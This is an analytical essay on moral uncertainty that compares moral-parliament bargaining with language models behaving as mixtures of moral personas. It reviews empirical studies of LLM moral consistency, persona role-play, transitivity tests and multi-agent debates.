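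Newberry and Ord conclude that the parliament faces a dilemma. If it considers decisions separately, it can produce a series of choices that is worse on every theory than another available series. The number of delegates for each theory depends only on credence, so in separate sittings delegates can't concede a matter that is minor on their theory in return for winning a more important one later. Settling everything in one sitting avoids this problem, but the agent then has to think through every choice she will ever face. Newberry and Ord fall back on their common-sense test for what should go to the parliament.

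Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a more principled answer, decisionism, on which the options in a sitting are all the plans the agent can decide on at that moment. Nobody can decide on a plan for the rest of her life, but almost anyone can settle two connected questions together, so the doctor can decide in January what she will do in June. Delegates who vote on the whole plan have no reason to start the programme and then cancel it, since both sides would rather never start. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave open exactly what it takes to be able to decide on a plan, and decisionism doesn't help with unforeseen decisions.

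### Trading one decision for another

The parliament's remaining advantage is that its delegates can trade. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes someone evenly divided between two theories who has 100 units of money to spend now and will have another 100 later. She can buy D or E now and E or F later. Each unit has the following value.

| | D (now only) | E (now or later) | F (later only) |
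|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| T2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

If each theory controls half the money on both occasions and there is no deal, T1's half goes to D and then E, while T2's goes to E and then F. The total value is 750 on each theory. But T2 can agree to spend its half on D now in return for T1 spending its half on F later, which raises the total to 1,100 on each.

A persona mixture gets only 750 in expectation, whether it draws a new character for each decision or keeps the same one throughout, because the character drawn for the first decision has nobody to make a deal with. If the draw is lasting, T1's character buys D and then E, which is worth 1,200 on T1 and 300 on T2. T2's character does the reverse, so the average on each theory is 750.

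Lloyd also replies to the worry about giving one moment authority over the rest. On his view, the agent should ask what deals her theories would have made if she had always had her present credences and evidence, rather than simply honour the deals they made in the past. If she has largely given up T1 by the time of the second decision, its claim to repayment shrinks accordingly.

Some voting rules share out decisions over time without deals or lotteries. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study rules under which a group that agrees in every round gets at least its share of the decisions. One of their rules works without knowledge of future rounds, and they suggest using such rules to simulate a moral parliament. If T1 had 60% of the votes and T2 had 40%, and they disagreed on five decisions, T1 would win three and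 T2 two. Fresh draws with the same weights produce that split only 35% of the time, and about 8% of the time T2 wins nothing.

These rules count every decision equally, so T2's two wins might come on questions that hardly matter to it. They also work best when the decisions are independent, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. In the doctor's case, a rule that had let T1 start the programme might then give T2 a turn, and T2 would cancel the programme. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) raises a similar concern about a proportional rule that handles decisions in batches, because the decisions in one batch may be inconsistent with those in the next. The alternative is to combine everyone's views into one scoring rule and apply it to every decision, which is closer in spirit to MEC.

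### Ten thousand conversations

The best argument for the draw is that, over many conversations, it divides the answers almost exactly in proportion to the weights. Suppose 10,000 doctors bring the same question to a model whose weights are 60% for T1's character and 40% for the other, and each conversation makes an independent draw. The share of answers from T1's character will typically be within about half a percentage point of 60%, since √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 10,000) is 0.0049, and within one point about 95% of the time. Over ten conversations, the typical gap is more than 15 points. However many conversations there are, no single doctor receives a compromise.

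This resembles dividing a budget among theories, which some philosophers defend. In Lloyd's main example, a banker has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours charities for future generations. He thinks she should split her donations 60 to 40. If each theory values its own cause five times as highly as the other, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8*h*, where *h* is the percentage that goes to health. Under MEC she should therefore give everything to health, which scores 340, while the proportional split scores 308. Lloyd accepts the lower score because he doubts that scores from different theories can be compared at all.

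Lloyd also connects the split with repeated lotteries. Where a resource comes in indivisible units, he would hold a separate lottery for each one. As the number of units grows, each theory's share approaches the agent's credence in it. Lloyd doesn't discuss language models, but conversations could serve as the units. The model's influence would then be the budget, and each character would control a share of it.

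The comparison is weakened by the fact that, in Lloyd's theory, resources are split proportionally only when no deal would benefit every side. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who defend a similar view, describe a donor, Jane, who is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. Under the first theory, she should fund fertility treatment, and under the second, contraception. If she gives half to each, the effects cancel out. Mosquito nets against malaria are good under both theories, though not the best option under either, so the theories' representatives agree to spend all her money on nets.

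Now suppose that 10,000 donors like Jane consult a persona mixture with equal weights. About half of them fund fertility treatment and half fund contraception, so their money achieves almost nothing on either theory. Having more donors makes the cancellation more reliable. Evening out gives each theory its starting share, but it never reaches the deal that would be better on both. Rethink Priorities likewise finds it odd to think of one person's budget as divided among worldviews with conflicting aims.

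Someone who bets on a die many times can expect good and bad rolls to balance, but moral mistakes don't balance in this way over many choices. As Lloyd points out, a theory that is right about one choice is right about every choice of exactly the same type. With a fresh draw for each of the 10,000 doctors, about 4,000 get the wrong answer if T1 is true, and about 6,000 do if T2 is true. A model that always followed T1 would mislead none of them if T1 is true and all of them if T2 is true. With 60% credence in T1, the expected number of wrong answers is 4,800 for fresh draws and 4,000 for always following T1. But fresh draws rule out the worst case, in which all 10,000 doctors get the wrong answer, and someone who fears that above all might accept 800 more expected mistakes to avoid it.

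### What the average leaves out

The defence works best for small choices whose effects add up, such as many modest donations to causes that don't interfere with each other. It is much weaker where a partial result is worthless. In the flooded mines case, Kaczmarek and colleagues note that all the animals would drown if the rescuer divided her bricks between the two shafts.

Evening out fails for a single irreversible decision. If T1's character tells the doctor to break a confidence, her patient gains nothing from the 4,000 other conversations in which the model advised keeping the secret. If a government asks a model only once whether to start a war, there is no series of answers to even out.

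**Like cases.** Two doctors who describe the same case in the same words have a 48% chance of getting opposite answers (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Fairness gives no reason for a lottery here, because advice isn't scarce like a single dose of medicine that two patients need. The model could tell both doctors to give the patient a day, which both theories rank above the draw.

Experiments can partly measure how often real models treat like cases differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models from 2024 and 2025 2,939 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When a model judged the same text again, its verdict differed in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. They used a temperature of 0.4, and a higher setting would probably produce more disagreement.

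Wording mattered more than chance. Minor edits, such as changing the weather in a story, altered 7.5% of verdicts, and chance alone would account for most of those changes. Retelling the story from another point of view, with the underlying conflict unchanged, altered 24.3%. The format of the task had the largest effect. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied where the instructions appeared and whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. The verdicts don't show which character, if any, was speaking. Nokhiz and colleagues found contradictions even when they held a model to one school of ethics, so a different verdict doesn't necessarily mean that the character changed.

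But if wording does shift the weights, large numbers won't remove the inequality. Suppose half of the 10,000 doctors write in a style that raises the weight of T1's character to 80%, and the other half in a style that lowers it to 40%. The defence is still right that the overall split is 60 to 40, but one group hears from T1's character twice as often as the other. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva worry that outcomes may depend on how skilfully people present their case. The overall split may also change, because an update to the model or its filters can shift the weights in every conversation at once, and then the draws no longer share the same odds.

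Evening out also means that characters with very little weight will appear. Narrow training can leave a malicious character in the mixture. If that character has a weight of 0.1% in every conversation, it will almost certainly appear between 900 and 1,100 times in a million conversations. Someone who starts ten conversations a day has a 50% chance of encountering it within ten weeks.

A theory with 0.1% credence would have one delegate in a parliament of 1,000. That delegate could bargain, but the agent would never act on a motion that the other 999 all opposed. In a persona mixture, a character with the same share completely controls about one conversation in a thousand. A developer could remove every character below some threshold, say 1%, but this would also remove harmless minority views, and the answers would no longer divide in proportion to the original weights.

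## Measuring whether a model is a mixture of characters or one undecided character

OpenAI's o3-mini split 53 to 47 on the footbridge case, which could mean that it draws between two decided characters or that it always answers as one undecided character. The difference matters for the comparison with a parliament because, in a draw between decided characters, the outlook that isn't drawn has no influence on the answer. An undecided character may at least have considered both sides, even if its verdicts are then random.

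### One question can't settle it

Suppose the doctor's model tells her to break the patient's confidence in 60% of fresh conversations and to keep it in the other 40%. Score each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0. The variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A standard result called the law of total variance divides this figure into two parts:

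Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *K*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *K*]),

where *Y* is the score and *K* is the character speaking. The first part is the variation within characters, or how much each one's answers vary when the doctor repeats the question. The second is the variation between characters, or how far apart their average answers are.

| | Within characters | Between characters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two decided characters, weights 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
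| One undecided character | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Two characters with the same weights who say yes 90% and 15% of the time | 0.105 | 0.135 | 0.24 |

Asking this one question in fresh conversations measures only the total. Even after a million conversations, the doctor would know the 60% very precisely but nothing about how the 0.24 divides.

To find out, she needs more than one answer from the same conversation. She might next ask whether to tell a dying patient a painful truth that can do him no good. The duty-minded character says to keep the confidence and tell the truth, and the consequence-minded character says the opposite on both questions. With two decided characters, both answers in a conversation always come from the same outlook. An undecided character who favours consequences 60% of the time, independently on each question, gives a mixed pair, with one answer from each outlook,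 in 48% of conversations. The two leaning characters in the last row give a mixed pair in 21% of conversations. If each character leans equally strongly on both questions and answers them independently, the share of mixed pairs is twice the variation within characters.

Ten conversations would nearly settle the extreme cases, because the undecided character would complete all ten without a mixed pair only about once in 700 attempts.

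The same outlook should require "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, because a model reads its own earlier answers. If duty required "yes" both times, a model that tended to repeat itself would look like a mixture of firm characters. Even with questions designed this way, an undecided speaker might stick to duty after arguing from it once, just to be consistent, and counting verdicts can't rule this out. But a model that settles on an outlook by chance and keeps it for the rest of the conversation is by definition behaving as a persona mixture, much as the chatbot in the guessing game behaves as if it had chosen an object.

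The same division works with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a model always gives the same answer and highest when its answers split evenly. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) applied it to 32 open models choosing which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. A model may pick each side half the time because it answers consistently within each scenario but favours different sides in different scenarios, or because its answers are split within every scenario. Kwon and colleagues separated these cases by dividing total entropy into the part within scenarios and the part that comes from differences between them. They found that confidence varied more from model to model than from one moral issue to another. However, the doctor's case requires dividing entropy across characters rather than scenarios.

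### Characters assigned by prompt

The simplest way to get a division across characters is to tell the model who it is. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) did this with 15 models from six families. They gave each model 100 short descriptions of people to play and put 30 questions from a standard questionnaire on moral values to each persona, ten times over, which comes to 30,000 requests per model. The model answered on a scale from 0 to 5. (Costa and Vicente later used the same method to study models trained on insecure code.)

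For each persona *p* and question *q*, they calculated the standard deviation of the repeated ratings, *σ*(*p*, *q*), which is the square root of the variance. They then defined

moral robustness = 1 ÷ (average of *σ*(*p*, *q*) over all personas and questions).

Moral susceptibility is the standard deviation of the 100 personas' average ratings on a question, averaged over the 30 questions. A robust model gives nearly the same rating each time it plays a given role, and a susceptible one gives very different ratings in different roles.

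| Model | Robustness | Average spread within a role | Susceptibility (spread between roles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

Robustness varied by a factor of about 33 across the models, but susceptibility by a factor of only 1.6. The two measures were almost uncorrelated. Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and size made no systematic difference. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, which differs between companies, and susceptibility mainly from pre-training, which is similar across companies. That is plausible, but five of the six families had only two models each, and nobody measured a model before and after post-training.

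In all 15 models, the ratings varied more between roles than within them. One persona averaged 4.6 out of 5 on respect for authority and another 1.6, compared with 2.6 when the models were given no role. So models can produce distinct moral characters without blending them.

This doesn't show that an ordinary assistant draws one of those characters when a user asks it for advice. The prompt sets one persona's weight in the mixture formula close to 1, so the experiment measures how that persona answers, not the weights in a conversation where nobody has assigned a role. Much the same limitation applies to the ethical characters that Del Pinal and colleagues trained into separate models.

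The low temperature setting also makes indecision harder to see. Costa and colleagues used 0.1, which in effect raises the odds between two answers to the tenth power. A character who would split 60 to 40 at a temperature of 1 then has odds of about 58 to 1, and gives the same answer 98% of the time. When they raised the temperature on OpenAI's models, robustness fell quickly, while susceptibility changed more moderately. Answers within a role therefore vary more at the settings users ordinarily encounter than the table suggests. They also put each question in a separate prompt, so the results can't show whether a persona's answers to different questions are correlated within a conversation.

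Other researchers have found that assigned roles make less difference. In *When Prompting Fails to Sway*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) gave seven older models 200 personas assembled from details such as age, occupation, religion and country. On average, about 60% of the personas chose the same one of six possible answers to a question, and on some questions more than 95% did. With new sets of 200 personas, the overall pattern of answers barely changed. Demographic details may be a weaker guide to a person's values than the descriptions that Costa and colleagues used. Still, the result suggests that a model's usual values can persist when it plays a role. If so, experiments with assigned personas partly measure those usual values.

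*Staying with the Uncertainty* (Greco, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to making the distinction the doctor needs. One model played a user with an assigned persona, discussed an ethical dilemma with another model acting as a moral adviser, and filled in questionnaires before and after. Open models reproduced the ambiguity of human opinion because different personas took different positions, while closed models did so because each persona hedged. Two groups of models can therefore look similarly uncertain overall for opposite reasons, as in the table of variances. Personas written as lists of facts better captured the initial range of opinion, but those written as stories changed their minds more realistically. These personas also came from the prompt, so the finding doesn't show which pattern an assistant follows when it isn't assigned a persona.

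### Asking the ordinary assistant again

Several studies have repeatedly asked models moral questions without assigning them a role. In an early one, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues surveyed 28 models on 1,367 scenarios. About half the scenarios were clear-cut, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and the rest were ambiguous, such as whether to tell a white lie. They presented each scenario in six forms, varying the wording of the question and the order of the options, and sampled several answers to each form at a temperature of 1.

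Most models chose the sensible action in the obvious cases and were unsure in the ambiguous ones. Seven models, including GPT-4, had clear preferences even in the ambiguous cases, with an average entropy equivalent to a split of about 80 to 20. Part of such a split may come from wording. A model that always chose one action in five of the six question forms and the other in the sixth would split 83 to 17 with no randomness. Scherrer and colleagues therefore measured consistency across forms separately, and found that some small OpenAI models were confident on each form but changed their answer between forms.

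If the wording helps select the character, as the mixture formula allows, some of that inconsistency could come from a change of character. Scherrer and colleagues cleared the conversation after every question, so their results don't show whether it does.

In one later experiment, more recent models' answers hardly varied. For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models a set of mostly moral questions to learn their views before making them debate. They asked each question six times and calculated the entropy of the answers. The average entropy ranged from 0.011 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.021 for OpenAI's o3, on a scale from 0 (the same answer every time) to 1.10.

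Those numbers imply very few disagreements. If five of six answers agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.45, which was GPT-4o's highest value on any question. Its average of 0.0124 therefore means that four of the 145 questions had one differing answer each, or four answers out of 870. A second character who disagreed with the usual one on half the questions could have had a weight of only about 1%.

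This is good evidence against a large, lasting minority character in GPT-4o, at least on those questions. But the 145 questions were unusually stable, because Carro and colleagues started with 300 and discarded every question on which any of the four models changed its stance after a paraphrase. (They don't say that the averages cover only the remaining 145, but the arithmetic fits that number and not 300.) Some of the questions were also easy, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. The researchers also prompted the models to take a clear stance, which would have discouraged an undecided character from showing its doubts.

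Even without such an instruction, models seldom express indecision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models asked to allocate a donor kidney almost never did so, even when they could abstain, whereas people often decline to choose when the considerations are closely balanced. This is weak evidence against the idea that a split verdict comes from one undecided character, since an undecided person would probably say so. However, developers reward models for being helpful, and a model might learn to commit to an answer regardless of how much probability it gives that answer.

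Low entropy also isn't the same as having a stable character. *THEATRON* (2026) tested whether models stay in an assigned role over 102 stock-trading decisions per run. Across 20 combinations of model, method and stock, the entropy of the decisions had almost no correlation (0.03) with how much the same persona's returns varied between runs. A character can buy one day and sell the next, yet trade the same way in every run. Although the test covered trading rather than ethics, the same point applies to moral choices. Someone who keeps some promises and breaks others may be following one fixed rule about when promises count.

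### How narrow the range of values is

The reasons a model gives are also evidence, because if it drew its characters in roughly the proportions found among people, its reasons should be about as varied as theirs. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* with 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit advice forum, each with verdicts and reasons from users. They asked models about each dilemma as many times as there were human replies, and sorted the values mentioned in the reasons into 60 types.

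The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their value mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine of the ten were on both lists, but autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and only 5.5% of people's. The diversity of reasons given for a dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.46 for models and 0.57 for people. The gap was widest on the dilemmas where people disagreed most, and on these even the best models often gave one dominant verdict.

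So the models draw from much less than the full range of human moral outlooks, which fits the view that post-training concentrates the mixture weights. But more than one character could remain. Two characters might both talk about autonomy and care but rank them differently, and a count of values would miss that disagreement. The comparison is also between one model and many people, each of whom may have quite narrow concerns.

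Russo and colleagues also tried to widen the range in two ways that amount to building a mixture. First, they pooled answers from several models, which matched the split of human verdicts better than any single model did. Second, they wrote a program to draw a set of values at random before each answer, based on the values people mention when discussing that topic, and they told the model to reason from that set. By their measures, this improved the match with people by 64.3% and the diversity of values by 13.1%. A program outside the model makes this draw, so we know it happens. The size of the improvement suggests the models weren't already making a similar draw.

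### A test from choice theory

A different test needs only fresh conversations. It comes from research on people whose choices vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose every character in a mixture has a fixed ranking of three options A, B and C, without ties, and consider the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". No ranking can satisfy all three, because they form a cycle, so each character satisfies at most two. Averaging over the characters gives

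P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

Since P(C over A) is 1 − P(A over C), this is the same as

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Each ranking also satisfies at least one of the three statements, so the left-hand side of the last line can't be below 0. If a model's choices break either limit, they can't have come from a mixture of consistent rankings with fixed weights, however many characters the mixture contains.

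According to *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015), Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that a chooser whose utilities vary at random behaves like a mixture of rankings. *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* attributes the inequalities to several later theorists, including Cohen and Falmagne, and McFadden and Richter. If choices among up to five options satisfy the inequalities for every three options, they always fit some mixture, but a full test with more options needs further conditions. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) credits Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober with the first statistically adequate test on people, in 2011. Psychologists have since used the method to separate variable choices from incoherent ones. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, for example, volunteers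 chose between each pair of five items up to 15 times.

In a simpler model, the chooser has one ranking and sometimes departs from it. This model requires only that the majority choices form a ranking, so if A is usually chosen over B and B is usually chosen over C, then A is usually chosen over C. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* by Kalenscher and colleagues, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) describe the two models as different ways to capture variable behaviour. Neither implies the other, as these invented percentages show.

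| A over B | B over C | A over C | Left-hand side | Fits a mixture of rankings | Majorities fit one ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 0.8 | yes | no |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 1.2 | no | yes |
| 90% | 90% | 20% | 1.6 | no | no |

In the second row, the majority choices form a cycle among A, B and C, even though each character's preferences could be consistent. The three-theory cycle that leaves a parliament without a winner when it votes on one pair at a time also passes the test, with a left-hand side of exactly 1.

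A model can pass the test without being a mixture. An undecided character who tossed a weighted coin for each pair could produce the first row without having any ranking. A mixture can also fail the test if its weights depend on the question. Suppose one character ranks A over B over C and the other has the reverse ranking. If the first has a weight of 90% when the question concerns A and B or B and C, but only 50% when it concerns A and C, the left-hand side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.3, so the model fails even though both characters are consistent.

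Temperature can also change the result. At a temperature of 0.5, each 60% in the second row becomes about 69% and the 40% becomes about 31%, so the left-hand side rises to about 1.08 and the same model fails.

### What models' choices look like

If a model's majority choices form a ranking, a single utility function can describe them by giving each option a number, with the model usually choosing the option with the higher number. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, tested 20 open models both for such a ranking and for a mixture of rankings. The models chose between gambles with different prizes and chances of winning, and the researchers read the probability of each choice directly from the model instead of estimating it from samples. Many of the models violated consistent ranking substantially and systematically.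 The paper also cites earlier work on how utility-like structure emerges in larger models, but objects that this work did not systematically vary the conditions under which models stated their preferences.

The gambles came from experiments designed to make people choose inconsistently, so moral choices might have been more consistent. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to GPT-5.2 and to versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4. The models read short descriptions of wrongdoing, two at a time, and chose the worse one. Each description violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or not causing physical harm. Each model saw six sets of descriptions, ranging from severe to mild, in two orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

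In 36 of the 60 sets (12 per model), the majority choices fitted one ranking of the principles. Only eight sets fitted a single ranking that the model followed at least 90% of the time, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Thirteen sets fitted a mixture of rankings: five from GPT-5.2, five from DeepSeek, three from Grok, and none from Gemini or Llama 4.

Wasson and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of models sampling from several rankings. That seems right for a mixture with fixed weights. But the test is demanding, because seven principles form 35 groups of three, and a failure in any one group is enough to reject a mixture for the whole set. A model with one slightly uneven ranking could also fail. If it preferred A to B and B to C 99% of the time and A to C 90% of the time, the left-hand side would be 1.08.

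Swapping which description came first changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked causing physical harm first in its list of wrongs before the swap and second to last after it. The order may have shifted the weights on different characters, but a bias towards the first or second position would explain the reversal just as well without assuming any characters.

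The test also turned off the models' reasoning mode and used the probabilities of the first token. Models that reason at length before answering, which many people now use, may have more orderly preferences. Or the reasoning may settle which character speaks, in which case the first-token probabilities would not capture the draw of a character.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. Gemini was one of the four, although none of its individual sets had fitted a mixture. For example, a model might prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% and A to C 20% in one set, and 10%, 10% and 80% in another. Adding the first two figures and subtracting the third gives 1.6 for the first set and −0.6 for the second. A mixture requires a value between 0 and 1, so both sets fail. The averages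 are all 50%, which gives 0.5 and passes. A study that pools different wordings before looking for characters may therefore find a mixture that doesn't fit the model's choices under any single wording.

### Adding a compromise to the menu

A third option allows a further test that is directly relevant to the comparison with a parliament. The doctor could offer the model all three of her choices: warn the third person today (A), keep the secret (B), or give the patient a day (C). A mixture of the two single-minded characters would never pick C.

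The test also works if we don't know the characters' rankings. Any character who picks C from the full menu must rank C above A, so a mixture with fixed weights can't pick C more often from the full menu than when the only alternative is A. Suppose the model chose C in 40% of direct comparisons with A but in 80% of conversations that offered all three options. A mixture of fixed rankings could do that only if the larger menu changed the weights. A speaker looking for middle ground could do it because C is only a compromise when A and B are both on offer. The pairwise experiments couldn't have detected such a speaker, because they never offered a model more than two options.

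## Whether characters bargain inside a single answer

Drawing one of two single-minded characters can't produce a compromise, but a model that represents both at once might produce one as it writes. The simplest test is to put both characters in the same prompt.

### Two characters in one prompt

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small to mid-sized models eight pairs of opposed personas, including a buyer and a seller, a risk-taker and a risk-avoider, and a Kantian and a utilitarian. Each prompt gave the two personas equal authority, told the model to answer as one person and included no rule for settling conflicts. The models answered 20 tasks per pair, ten favouring each side. Another model classified the form of every answer and rated how far it leaned towards either persona, from −2 to 2.

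One persona dominated in 45% of the answers, much as if the model had drawn that character alone. In another 30%, the model blended the two into a single position, and in 23% it set out both sides without choosing. Compromise is probably less likely in an ordinary conversation, since users rarely tell a model to play two characters at once.

When asked directly whether the two personas were compatible, the models identified a conflict 72% of the time. But only 22% of their answers to the tasks mentioned the conflict, and 42% gave no hint of any tension. A doctor who got a one-sided answer would probably not learn that the prompt contained a second character.

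Compromise was rarer between the Kantian and the utilitarian. As described, the Kantian holds that lying, breaking a promise and sacrificing an innocent person are wrong in themselves, however good the results. The utilitarian holds that no act is forbidden in itself and that any of those three can be right if it produces the most well-being. Of roughly 1,800 answers for this pair, 282 (about 16%) were compromises. Of these compromises, 46% sat at the midpoint (about 7% of all answers for the pair), 32% leaned towards the utilitarian and 22% towards the Kantian.

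The tasks may explain some of this, because they came from research on moral dilemmas, many of which have only two options. With equal numbers of seats, the Nash bargain in a two-option dilemma would be an even lottery, so a one-sided answer doesn't show that bargaining failed. But over many answers, an even lottery should average close to zero, and the answers leaned towards the Kantian by 0.25 points when the prompt named the Kantian first and by 0.55 when it named the utilitarian first.

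### Why a blended answer is not yet a bargain

Suppose a model with both characters in its prompt tells the doctor to give her patient a day (C) instead of warning the third person today (A) or keeping the secret (B). Whether a parliament would also choose C depends on the doctor's credences. With the scores invented earlier and the draw as the fallback, the Nash bargain changes with those credences as follows.

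| Credence in T1 (consequences) | Nash bargain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 84% chance of C, 16% chance of B |
| 60% | C for certain |
| 80% | 53% chance of A, 47% chance of C |

A model that always recommended C would match the bargain in the middle row only. To find out whether a model bargains, an experimenter would have to vary the credences stated in the prompt and see whether the answers changed to match. Lee and colleagues gave the personas equal authority throughout, so their results can't show this.

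Their results do show that influence depends on things that should not matter in a parliament. The order of the names shifted the Kantian pair's average by 0.3 points, although seating order gives no theory more credence. The wording of the prompt also mattered. One version described the model as both characters, another listed what it believed "as" each of them, and a third merged the two descriptions without naming either. Switching between these versions moved an average of 28% of the answers into a different category, such as from compromise to dominance, compared with 3% for ordinary paraphrases. The Kantian pair was the least sensitive, at about 12%. Listing the personas separately produced more answers that set out both sides, and leaving out their names produced more one-sided answers.

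An answer classed as a compromise can also favour one side. Across all eight pairs, 35% of the compromises leaned to one side, or 54% when a second model did the judging. In the buyer and seller pair, 62% favoured the buyer. An answer can mention both parties' concerns and still give one of them less than it would expect from a coin toss.

### Parliaments built on purpose

Some researchers have built the missing procedure outside the model. An early design, in *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023), takes its idea directly from Newberry and Ord. Each moral theory has its own delegate, made up of three models: one writes an answer, one rewrites the other delegates' answers, and one scores answers from 0 to 1 by how well they fit the theory. The answers circulate until every delegate has revised each of them. The answer with the highest credence-weighted total score wins.

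In one illustration, twenty people are stranded on an island with little food. The virtue ethicist proposes feeding those in need. The deontologist adds that everyone has a right to some food, and the utilitarian adds that whatever remains should reward useful work. The three end with a proposal that none of them made at the start.

The final vote is less parliamentary than it looks, because adding up credence-weighted scores is MEC with every theory's scores confined to the same range. In the doctor's case, A would score 0.6 and C, the compromise, would score 0.586, so A would win unless the rewriting raised C's total. Suppose the consequence-minded delegate shortened the patient's deadline in C to this evening, which raised C's score on T1 from 6.7 to 7.5 and lowered its score on T2 from 4.6 to 4.4. C's total would then be 0.626, and it would beat A.

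Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring, not whether the delegates would reach good compromises. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers that people had scored separately for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, then had the models score 20 more. The squared error was 57% lower, on average, than when the models saw no examples and gave one score for all three theories. This comparison put the single score at a disadvantage, because one number can't match three different human scores. For example, people had given the answer that lying is acceptable to prevent greater harm 0 for deontology, 1 for utilitarianism and 0.3 for virtue ethics.

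Later systems have run actual debates, usually without the credences. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, had six characters, all played by OpenAI's o3, discuss how to share 32 ventilators among 58 patients. They made opening statements, replied to one another and voted by secret ballot on four fixed policies. Zohny then replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a Kantian and a legal adviser and ran the debate again. Both panels chose to rank patients by their chances of survival and settle ties with a weighted lottery, but they argued for it differently and the voting coalitions changed. Zohny attributes these changes to the new members, but each panel debated only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so chance may account for some of them.

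Each of Zohny's characters had one vote, as if the person deciding gave equal credence to the views of a disability-rights advocate, an intensive-care nurse and a utilitarian. The characters also couldn't add to Zohny's list of four policies, so they could agree on a compromise only if it was already on the list.

Agreement in such a debate may not reflect the characters' arguments. According to *Preserving Disagreement* (2026), simulated delegates tend to converge on the same option whatever their assigned values. When each value perspective ran on a different small model instead of a shared one, the concentration of first choices in a child-welfare scenario fell from 70.9% to 46.1%. The characters in a persona mixture all share one network, so its own leanings may be why they agree.

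Discussion can also push a verdict in a particular direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models accept violations of moral norms more readily after group discussion than when judging alone. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that verdicts depended strongly on the debate's format and speaking order. Neither effect reflects a change in how likely any moral theory is to be true.

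### Several voices before the answer

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so several characters can speak within one response. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined how DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B reasoned about 8,262 problems in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. Both models questioned themselves, changed perspective and reconciled conflicting views more often than similar models without reasoning training. After adjusting for the length of the reasoning, reconciliation was 19 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1 than in its counterpart. In the reasoning about one chemistry problem, a judging model identified five voices, including a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions.

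This back-and-forth seems to improve the models' reasoning. In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, Kim and colleagues strengthened an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". The model's reasoning then contained more internal debate, and its accuracy on arithmetic puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. In other models, self-questioning and shifts of perspective emerged when training rewarded only correct answers in the right format.

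But these voices differed in personality and expertise, not in moral theory, and most of the problems had a right answer. When the sceptic catches a mistake in a sum, the other voice concedes because it was wrong. A delegate who accepts a compromise still thinks her own option is best, but gives it up in exchange for something. A chain of thought can contain plenty of persuasion without any such exchange.

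On moral questions, reasoning does bring in several outlooks. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5 and two open models reason in four steps about 1,200 scenarios. Another model divided 100 points among five schools of ethics at each step, according to how much the reasoning drew on them. The leading school changed between 55% and 58% of consecutive steps, and only 16% to 18% of the chains kept the same leading school throughout. So a single answer usually contains more than one moral voice, at least when the prompt asks for this. (The third step told the models to consider "multiple perspectives", and all three then became more utilitarian.)

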